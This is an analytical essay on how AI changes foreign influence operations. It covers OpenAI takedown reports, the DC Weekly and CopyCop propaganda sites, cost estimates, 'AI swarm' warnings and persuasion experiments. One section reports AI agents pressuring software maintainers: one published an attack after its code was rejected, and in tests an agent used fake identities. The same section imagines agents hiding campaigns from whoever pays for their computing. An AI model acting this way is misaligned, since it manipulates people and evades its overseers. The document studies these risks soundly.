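Famous cases are a biased sample, since people remember the campaigns that seemed to matter. Shapiro and his colleagues have tried to list every campaign. *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2023) counts only coordinated campaigns by states, or by the ruling parties of autocracies, that use content made to look as if it comes from the country they target. An earlier edition, described in 2020 by IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, listed 76 foreign and 20 domestic efforts between 2011 and 2019. Some governments had hired marketing firms to run them. Russia conducted 64 per cent of the 23 foreign efforts added that year, according to Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs August 10, 2020* (2020).

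The list has since grown to more than 100 foreign operations. In a separate project, Kevin Greene and his students looked for foreign interference in every election held in 2024, a year in which more than 70 countries voted. Greene reports that foreign states or groups linked to them targeted roughly a quarter of these elections (*Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*, 2025). He counts attempts whether or not they had any effect, and includes attacks on voting systems as well as propaganda.

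According to Shapiro's 2025 assessment, foreign campaigns of this kind peaked in 2018, and by 2023 only China and Russia were starting new ones. The Iranian activity in 2024 described earlier may have been part of an older campaign. Most governments have stopped running these campaigns abroad, though many still run them at home. More countries would probably have adopted the method if it were a cheap and reliable way to change foreign elections. But some governments may have stopped because platforms got better at catching them, and others may still be running campaigns undetected.

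Shapiro thinks few Americans see such campaigns directly, so any large effect there must come through another channel, such as domestic media. He thinks small, short-lived effects are possible on less prominent issues. He also notes that researchers have hardly studied operations in countries at war, where people might most need information and have the fewest ways to check it. Greene adds that experts can reliably identify the sponsor of an operation in only a handful of countries, mostly Western ones. The failures in the United States may be weak evidence about places that nobody has studied.

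### What human labour costs

The price of human propaganda can be estimated roughly from the IRA's records. Its employees earned about $700 a month, and English-speaking staff up to about $1,000. The American department published more than 1,000 pieces of content a week in the summer of 2016. If all 80 of its employees earned $1,000, each piece cost about $18 in wages. This figure is approximate because some former employees described higher pay for Facebook work, and it excludes rent, managers, servers and advertising.

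Finding suitable people was probably harder than paying them. Applicants for the Facebook department had to pass a test of their English and their ability to comment on American politics. Managers gave staff lists of American holidays and arranged day and night shifts to match American time zones. The agency also had too few people to run every persona at once. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studied its tweets, found that it used its left-wing accounts in one hour and its right-wing accounts in the next, moving staff as events required.

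An operation with a large staff is also hard to keep secret. Savchuk and several of her colleagues described their work to reporters, and hackers leaked internal IRA documents as early as 2014. The Chinese emails and the SDA files exist because people had to receive instructions and prove to their superiors they had done the work. An operation with five employees would leave fewer witnesses and less correspondence.

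The IRA depended on real Americans to pass on its posts, so more or better writing would not necessarily have given it a larger audience. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures to foreign influence accounts on Twitter came from retweets, mostly by ordinary users. One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the agency's posts that appeared in people's feeds.

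## What does AI change in how a campaign is run?

A language model can now do most of the desk work that the Internet Research Agency's employees did, but it can't supply the ordinary users who shared their posts. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from AI companies, which can read what operators type into their chatbots. Two OpenAI reports from 2026 draw on such records to describe six covert influence operations. The sample is skewed because it includes only operators who used an American company's chatbot and got caught. Operators who run a model on their own computers leave no chat records for these companies to read.

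### The stages of a campaign

A campaign begins with deciding whom to target and what to tell them. IRA staff studied what Americans wrote online, and software can now do much of this reading. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. According to the reports, the teams used AI to monitor and profile people, mostly with models on their own computers. Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) describes leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company close to the country's security services. GoLaxy combined data mining with generative AI to track particular social media users' opinions and write messages tailored to them. It is not known whether those messages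 persuaded anyone.

In October 2025 the same ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. People can write a plan like this without AI, but this campaign still lacked an audience. OpenAI found traces of it online, including YouTube videos with at most four views.

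Operators next invent the people who will seem to be speaking. Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency stole American identities or made them up. Operators can now generate a profile picture and a plausible life story with an AI model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group in China, probably employees of a private company working for provincial governments, who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. The group asked ChatGPT to write messages from these immigrants to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. If this had worked, a real person would have delivered the group's message to an audience of real people.

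AI can't give a new account a history, however. One page that posed as a Kenyan news outlet had started out as "Farmtown5", which suggests that its Russian operators got it from a supplier.

AI saves the most labour in writing. Operators now ask for comments in batches, whereas employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency wrote them one at a time. An operation in Argentina defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest there. It used ChatGPT to write short general news items for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, then articles about the case, then comments praising or agreeing with those articles. The operation still used traditional management methods. Someone had sent a hired operator in Pakistan instructions to post 20 times a day from every fake account and report progress daily, and he asked ChatGPT to help him carry them out.

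Operators also try to disguise AI's writing style. Several removed the long dashes that ChatGPT often uses, and in one article on a Ghanaian website this left a garbled sentence.

For a foreign operator, AI translation may matter even more than AI writing. The IRA had to test applicants' English, whereas people who type in Russian or Chinese can now publish in Spanish, Italian or Japanese. Translation software could already do part of this, but a language model can also imitate the tone of a casual comment. Campaigns still make language mistakes. The one against Takaichi, which doesn't seem to have used ChatGPT for its posts, launched with an awkward Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" and later switched to a more natural version.

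Making images used to require someone who could draw or edit photographs. A second Chinese group in the June report asked ChatGPT for cartoons about tariffs that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. Hanhijärvi lists other examples, such as artificial news presenters, cloned voices of politicians and voice-overs with an American accent. She rates most of the images that Russian networks made for their invented journalists as medium to low quality.

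AI has helped less with posting. It can write code to automate logins, and the group behind the fake immigrants also had ChatGPT extract usernames and format spreadsheets. But someone has to obtain the accounts and keep the platforms from closing them. The group wrote a lot about this problem in its internal reports. According to the Chinese status reports, platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within the first few days.

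The last stage is to find out what worked. Operators used to send their superiors copies of their posts or of press coverage, and some now have ChatGPT write up their results. This may only make the usual exaggerations read better. The group behind the fake immigrants also planned to keep testing topics, formats and audiences, as advertisers have done for decades. OpenAI doesn't describe any case of a model reading the results and changing the campaign by itself.

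Hanhijärvi, whose data end in September 2025, concludes that AI has mostly strengthened tactics that Chinese and Russian operators already used. The operations OpenAI described in 2026 fit this conclusion. As far as OpenAI could see, people were still in charge of all of them.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

These reports show how operators use AI, but not how much difference it makes. Researchers had an unusual chance to measure that difference with DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything the site published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

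Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles word for word from a few sources, mainly the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, changing little except the name of the original outlet. From that day on, a language model rewrote the articles, which now came largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The evidence is in notes that the model sometimes left in the published text. One note said that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively, as the instructions required. The model also helped choose stories by rating their importance, and gave a score of 75 to a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax agency.

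After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues had software divide each article among 28 topics and then calculated its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \ln p_i$$

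Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero. The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. For an article with two topics, that is like going from a 91–9 split to an 83–17 split.

This measures how mixed the average article is, which is an odd way to judge a website's range. A site that published equal numbers of pure gun stories and pure football stories would score zero. The sources are better evidence. A site that only copies needs originals that already have the right slant, whereas a model can add the slant to a neutral article or translate a Russian one. The subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly an article seems to mention guns, the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The researchers can't tell whether the operators intended this.

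They also tested persuasiveness by having 880 Americans each read an article about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups of readers found the website equally credible.

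AI seems to have increased the output without making the articles noticeably worse. But with only twenty articles on one subject, the test can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. The older articles were also professional work that the site had stolen, so the test compares AI rewriting with competent human propaganda. And the researchers can't rule out other changes at the time of the switch, such as new staff or a bigger budget.

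Most of what DC Weekly published was filler that made it look like a real newspaper. The site existed mainly to publish more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Publishing 2.4 times as much filler may make the site more convincing, but it doesn't mean that 2.4 times as many people believed the invented stories.

### The instructions behind CopyCop

After journalists exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly set up similar sites. Investigators call a large network of such sites CopyCop. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop websites, from the year to 1 December 2025, with 2,385 human-written articles from the French press.

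Leftover instructions or comments from the model appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. Some articles included text presenting the model as an expert with over 30 years of experience. Others switched to English mid-sentence. If the automatic search for these mistakes was accurate, about 9 per cent of the articles contain one. The operators evidently published articles that nobody had read through.

The most informative leftover is a ten-point checklist at the end of a published article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, showing how the model had handled each instruction. The instructions included rewriting the original in French, leaving out any mention of other media, condemning President Macron, Ukraine's president and Ukraine's military leadership, speaking well of Vladimir Putin, and dwelling on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. According to the checklist, the original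 didn't mention the French economy, but the model added some economic criticism anyway. The IRA's managers had to give their staff such instructions every day, whereas CopyCop's operators could write them once and apply them to thousands of articles.

The articles show signs of these instructions. About 11 per cent of their sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32 per cent in the ordinary press, which is consistent with the model being told to remove references to other media. They were also vaguer and more negative. Nearly a tenth of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, so the network was reusing text even though new text costs almost nothing to generate. Because the two groups differ in many other ways, Icard and colleagues can't tell how much of the contrast is due to AI and how much to propaganda.

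Insikt Group, the research team of a security company, had concluded that CopyCop's operators used models from Meta's Llama 3 family on their own computers, probably including versions modified not to refuse requests. Icard and colleagues checked this by asking seven models to rewrite CopyCop articles and human-written ones, on the theory that a model makes fewer changes to text that resembles its own. All three suspected Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less, but so did two other models, and one of those, from the French company Mistral, showed the strongest pattern. The test therefore supports the suspicion but doesn't identify the model. If the operators did run the models on their own computers, no AI company could have refused their requests or closed their account.

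### What a million posts cost

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of a word. A post of about 100 English words is roughly 130 tokens, so a million posts are 130 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the text costs

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 130}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$10 = \$1{,}300$$

OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output from GPT-5 when the model launched in August 2025. Prices vary widely between models and change often, but even at five times that price the million posts would cost only $6,500. The model also has to read its instructions and the conversation it is joining. If that takes 1,000 tokens per post, it adds $1,250 at GPT-5's launch price for input. People writing one item every four minutes, the pace the IRA demanded of Ludmila Savchuk, would need about 5,600 twelve-hour shifts to produce the same number of posts.

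The calculation leaves out most of what a campaign needs. Operators need thousands of accounts to publish the posts, and replacements for those that platforms close. They must also hide their location and the connections between the accounts. Most importantly, they have to get people to see the posts.

The Chinese status reports suggest how much factors other than generating text matter. One claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. At $10 per million tokens, the text of 50,000 such posts would cost $65. But another report claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in a single province, and fewer than 150 of the 50,000 posts got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures. Some of the 300 presumably did other work, such as harassing dissidents, and bureaucracies don't always cut staff when they could. Still, the cost of generating text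 clearly didn't limit the campaign.

Another user in the same report worked for Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. He asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The proposals included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious one had a budget of up to $600,000 a year, and a million posts would cost about 0.2 per cent of that.

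The same user's tweets also suggest how much reach depends on an account's audience. He generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. The wording differed from tweet to tweet, and X's view counts may be inflated, but the number of followers is a much likelier explanation than the wording for a difference this large.

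### AI swarms

Operators could try to build that audience with more convincing fake people. The most prominent warning about this is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

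Older bot networks typically post the same message from many accounts at once, which makes them fairly easy to spot. In an AI swarm, one persona might post about fishing in a local group for six months, keep track of its friends there, and then express concern about a proposed dam. Another might pose as a student who argues with the first about everything except the dam. Neither persona's posts look suspicious on their own.

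The main danger the paper describes is synthetic consensus. Suppose 200 real people discuss the dam online, with 60 against it and 140 in favour. If 100 personas join the opponents, 160 of 300 voices are against the dam, and the apparent opposition rises from 30 to 53 per cent. Readers would reasonably treat 160 separate opinions as evidence, but 100 of them come from one source. The same problem undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined guesses to beat an expert's, which works only if people judge independently.

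The fake-upvote experiments described earlier make part of this plausible. But the Facebook election experiment suggests that a persona would have to become something like a close friend to get people to act, and nobody has shown that fake personas can do this with large numbers of voters.

Some of the capabilities a swarm needs already exist. Models can produce fluent text in different voices, agents can use tools and remember earlier conversations, and several agents can work together on a task. Hanhijärvi describes GoLaxy's system as able to hold conversations that adapted to individual users. The rest is a projection by Schroeder and colleagues, who expect swarms to settle into communities for years and gradually change those communities' language and identity, to harass critics out of public life, and to weaken trust in courts and electoral commissions until emergency rule seems acceptable.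 They call these harms conditional and say that platform design or a return to professional journalism could reduce them.

They suggest that a swarm could improve itself by running thousands of experiments an hour and spreading whichever message works best. This deserves particular scepticism, because each experiment needs real viewers. An operator needs roughly 43,000 views of each version to tell reliably whether a new wording raises the share of people who reply from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. A thousand such tests an hour would take about 86 million views an hour. Cleverer methods need fewer views, and larger differences are easier to detect, but a campaign whose posts get a few dozen views can learn almost nothing from them, however fast its software is. Even a popular campaign mostly sees likes and replies, which are weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

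The paper presents the IRA's 2016 campaign as an example of the limits that AI could remove, such as the cost and slowness of human staff. Those limits were real, but the IRA's tweets mostly reached committed Republicans, so an AI swarm would do better only if it were also good at reaching undecided people.

### Simulated campaigns

Testing a hidden swarm on real voters would be unethical, so some researchers simulate one. *IO Factory* is an artificial social network where language models play both the propagandists and the public. Several of its developers also worked on the swarm paper.

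A simulated campaign goes through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. In the main experiments, 10,000 simulated civilians shared the network with 1,000 simulated operators guided by a hidden manager. The developers ran each experiment 13 times and compared each run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. Each civilian's opinion on a topic was a number from 0 to 10. The campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three effects were statistically significant. About half of the civilians had some contact with an operator.

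These numbers depend on a rule the developers chose. When a civilian sees a relevant post, another language model judges how persuasive it is, and the software changes the civilian's opinion by

$$\Delta = p \times \tau \times u \times r \times \lambda \times d \times \gamma$$

where $p$ is the judged persuasiveness, $\tau$ is the civilian's trust in the source, $u$ is how easily this civilian changes opinion, $r$ shrinks with repetition, $\lambda$ is a general rate of change, $d$ is the direction in which the post pushes, and $\gamma$ is the judge's confidence. With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.4 for trust, 0.1 for the rate, 0.8 for confidence and 1 for the rest, one post moves the opinion by 0.016 points. If the developers doubled the rate $\lambda$, the same post would move it twice as far.

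The simulation can't show whether propaganda persuades people, because persuasion is built into its rules. Statistical significance only means that the effect is larger than the random variation between runs. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't add any information about people. The ratio of one operator to every ten civilians also favors the campaign, since it would mean five million fake accounts in a country with 50 million adults.

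Simulated civilians also lack much of what protects real ones. They don't hear from colleagues or have old loyalties beyond what their profiles specify, and they can't get bored and log off. The developers state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They offer the simulation as a way to trace how a message travels from a plan to a reader, and to practise recognising campaigns whose individual posts look harmless. It may be useful for those purposes even if its numbers are all wrong. To predict the effect of a real campaign, they would have to set the rate of change from observations of real people, which researchers don't have.

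### Could an AI run a campaign for its own ends?

In every campaign described so far, people chose the goal. Tegmark's story, in which an AI escapes its makers and buys up the media, requires an AI that chooses its own goal. In an intermediate case, an agent given an ordinary task might decide on its own to pressure a person who stands in its way.

Two cases from 2026 suggest that this can happen on a small scale. Both involved maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into shared software and are often volunteers. In February an AI agent published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code. Outsiders can't easily check how much the agent's owner had steered it. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported tests in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, a small version of synthetic consensus.

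People have used the same method with serious results. Several accounts, probably fake, pestered the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, until he shared control with a helpful newcomer. The newcomer later hid a back door in the program. An engineer discovered it by chance in March 2024. Pressuring one well-placed person can have a large effect, as in the scenario where an AI wins over its own company's executives.

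A lasting campaign aimed at a population is a very different task from influencing a maintainer, who can give the agent what it wants with a single decision that the agent sees immediately. Large numbers of voters would have to change their minds, and the agent would have no good way of telling whether they had. It would need thousands of accounts and a way to pay for them, and would have to replace them for months as platforms shut them down. It would also have to hide all this from whoever pays for its computing power and, if it ran on a company's servers, from the company, which can read its prompts.

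The goal would also have to last. An agent that attacks a maintainer to get its code accepted has no reason to continue once the code is in or the task is over. To influence an election, many copies of the system would have to keep pursuing the same goal through restarts and software updates without anyone renewing the instruction, and nothing like this happened in either maintainer case.

A person could give an AI agent a lasting goal without intending any deception. Someone might tell an agent to win support for a petition and leave it running for a year, and the agent might invent supporters. This could happen without the agent having any ambitions of its own if the task were badly supervised and the agent had access to enough accounts.

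## Is AI more persuasive than people?

An operator's chat records can show how much labour AI saves, but not whether the resulting propaganda is more persuasive. Testing that requires experiments that randomly assign what people read or whom they talk to, and researchers have run these with roughly 100,000 people since 2021. In typed conversations, the best recent models persuade people more than human experts do. It is far less clear how much this matters in an election, since few voters will choose to discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot.

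### Written propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test AI against real propaganda. It used GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than current ones, and six short articles that investigators had linked to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. GPT-3 wrote three new versions of each article, working from a sentence or two with its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border.

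Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's claim. Agreement was 43.5 per cent among those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4 per cent among those who read the human-written original, which implies persuasion rates of about 25 and 30 per cent. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point. Without them, the gap between AI and human propaganda was no longer statistically significant.

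Agreement rose to 52.7 per cent when the researchers gave the AI better instructions and counted only the best of its three versions on each topic. This method favours the AI, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best versions, and each topic had only one human article. Wack and colleagues later tested articles from the Russian site DC Weekly and also found no clear difference between AI and human writing.

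These persuasion rates are much higher than the estimates for Fox News, but the task was much easier. Readers had just seen the claim, and most had probably never thought about it. The experiments on a German news homepage showed that people can accept a new fact without changing their politics.

### Talking instead of reading

A chatbot can also respond to objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

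The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, raised average agreement by 11.8 points, for example from 50 to about 62. This does not mean that 12 per cent of people changed sides.

In the British study, some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of conversing with one, and their views moved by about 7 points. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, but the British study is much larger and so probably the better guide.

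### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But this was clear only among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models the increase was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. How a developer refines a model after its basic training therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

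The team also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. This added 2.3 points for two openly available Llama models. The smaller one improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

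An operator could therefore make a small model considerably more persuasive without an AI company's permission, but would need either someone else's reward model or tens of thousands of people willing to report their opinions before and after a conversation. Beth Barnes imagined a system that practised on 30 million conversations, more than 500 times as many as the researchers used, so their modest gains don't show what her system could achieve.

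Tailoring arguments to each individual added little to the AI's persuasiveness in the British experiments, though many people worry about it. Giving the model personal data, such as a person's age, party and reasons for their view, added 0.4 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point.

An earlier experiment had seemed to show a larger effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. Some opponents, human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with human opponents without it. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in about 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its advantage was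 0.36 points on the five-point agreement scale.

GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly beat the human debaters. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally claimed that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without them, but withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). They still estimate that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. In the three kinds of debate without personalised AI, participants tended to become more attached to the side they had to defend, so part of the personalised AI's advantage was that it avoided this reaction. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the debate.

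Facts helped more than personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens at length and asks about personal experiences. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

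Across the study, about 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

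This doesn't show that lying is persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably just gets more of them wrong. Propagandists have little reason to care about these errors, at least as long as nobody else in the conversation is checking the claims.

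### Chatbots against human experts

In the first comparisons with real campaign material, AI was about as persuasive as the human-made material. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the chatbot Claude in two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans. In one, people either talked to the chatbot about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. Both increased support by about 13 percentage points compared with an unrelated video. In the other, which covered three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

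Newer models did better, beating human campaign advertisements in two similar experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in the first of these, compared with 281 in the earlier test against advertisements.

A live human opponent is a better test than a pre-recorded advertisement, which can't respond to objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants had typed conversations with either a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. The conversations were about ten policy questions and typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

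The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

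| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers the 43 debaters who came back for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement could be due to chance.

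The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI reply at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This fits the 2025 finding about facts, but the experiment can't separate the effects of length, speed and number of claims because all three changed together. The researchers prevented people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might have done better.

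The tie supports the argument in *levels of superpersuasion* that a word limit can hold back even a very capable persuader. It also suggests that AI would have little advantage in the short posts and comments that many influence operations produce. But an AI that only matches champion debaters could still be very useful to an operator, because champions are rare and expensive. Running the chatbot cost Chen and colleagues about five cents per conversation.

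In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraising firm had worked for seven years. Compared with people who had a nonpolitical chat, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to one of 18 canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

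The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers'. It did not necessarily raise three times as much in total, because people in the comparison group could donate too. The canvassers' effect is also uncertain, with a range from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants were giving from £1 they had only just received, which is easier to give away than their own savings.

Methods that change people's opinions may not get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that conversations packed with information were less effective at this. How much a chatbot changed people's opinions could be unrelated to how much it changed what they did.

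### Candidates instead of policies

Most of these experiments concerned policies, on which many people have weak opinions. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates. According to 404 Media, 2,306 Americans took part in late August and early September 2024. They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two.

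The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Science in Poland reports that these effects are about four times as large as those of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Both chatbot effects are much smaller than the effects on policy opinions in Britain.

The researchers repeated the experiment before elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. The chatbots moved opposition voters there by around ten points, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The effect may have been larger than in the United States because Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, whereas Mark Carney had become leader of Canada's Liberal Party only in March 2025. Scientific American reports an even larger effect among 500 people who talked to a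 chatbot about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The television studies fit this pattern, with a much larger effect in Russia than in the United States.

In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had instructed them to be truthful. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary suggesting that this reflects imbalances in the information the models contain.

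### How quickly the effects fade

Much of the effect disappears within weeks or months. Chen and colleagues found that just over half of their chatbot's effect on a combined measure of immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. About a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month.

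The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

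Any effect ten months after a single 14-minute conversation is surprising. But a campaign that began the previous winter would need to talk to the same people again, and nobody knows whether later conversations would be as effective as the first.

### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Ordinary campaigns do far worse than the persuaders in these experiments. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on how canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising affected real voters. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade people months in advance, but the effect faded before election day.

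Political advertisements have only small effects even when people watch them. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The effects on opinions of the candidates and on voting intentions were small regardless of who made the advertisement or who saw it.

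The AI experiments had several advantages over a campaign. Researchers paid people to take part, so they didn't have to win anyone's attention. Participants in the 2025 British study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet on average they stayed for seven, which suggests that people who start a conversation often find it interesting. Getting them to start is much harder. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9 per cent) had a conversation of at least two messages.

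Americans and Britons surveyed for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found political outreach less acceptable if it used AI, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. However, they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may do little to protect them from being persuaded. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI.

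Participants also know they are in a study, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained reflect real persuasion, but a weaker one for the 11 points that disappeared.

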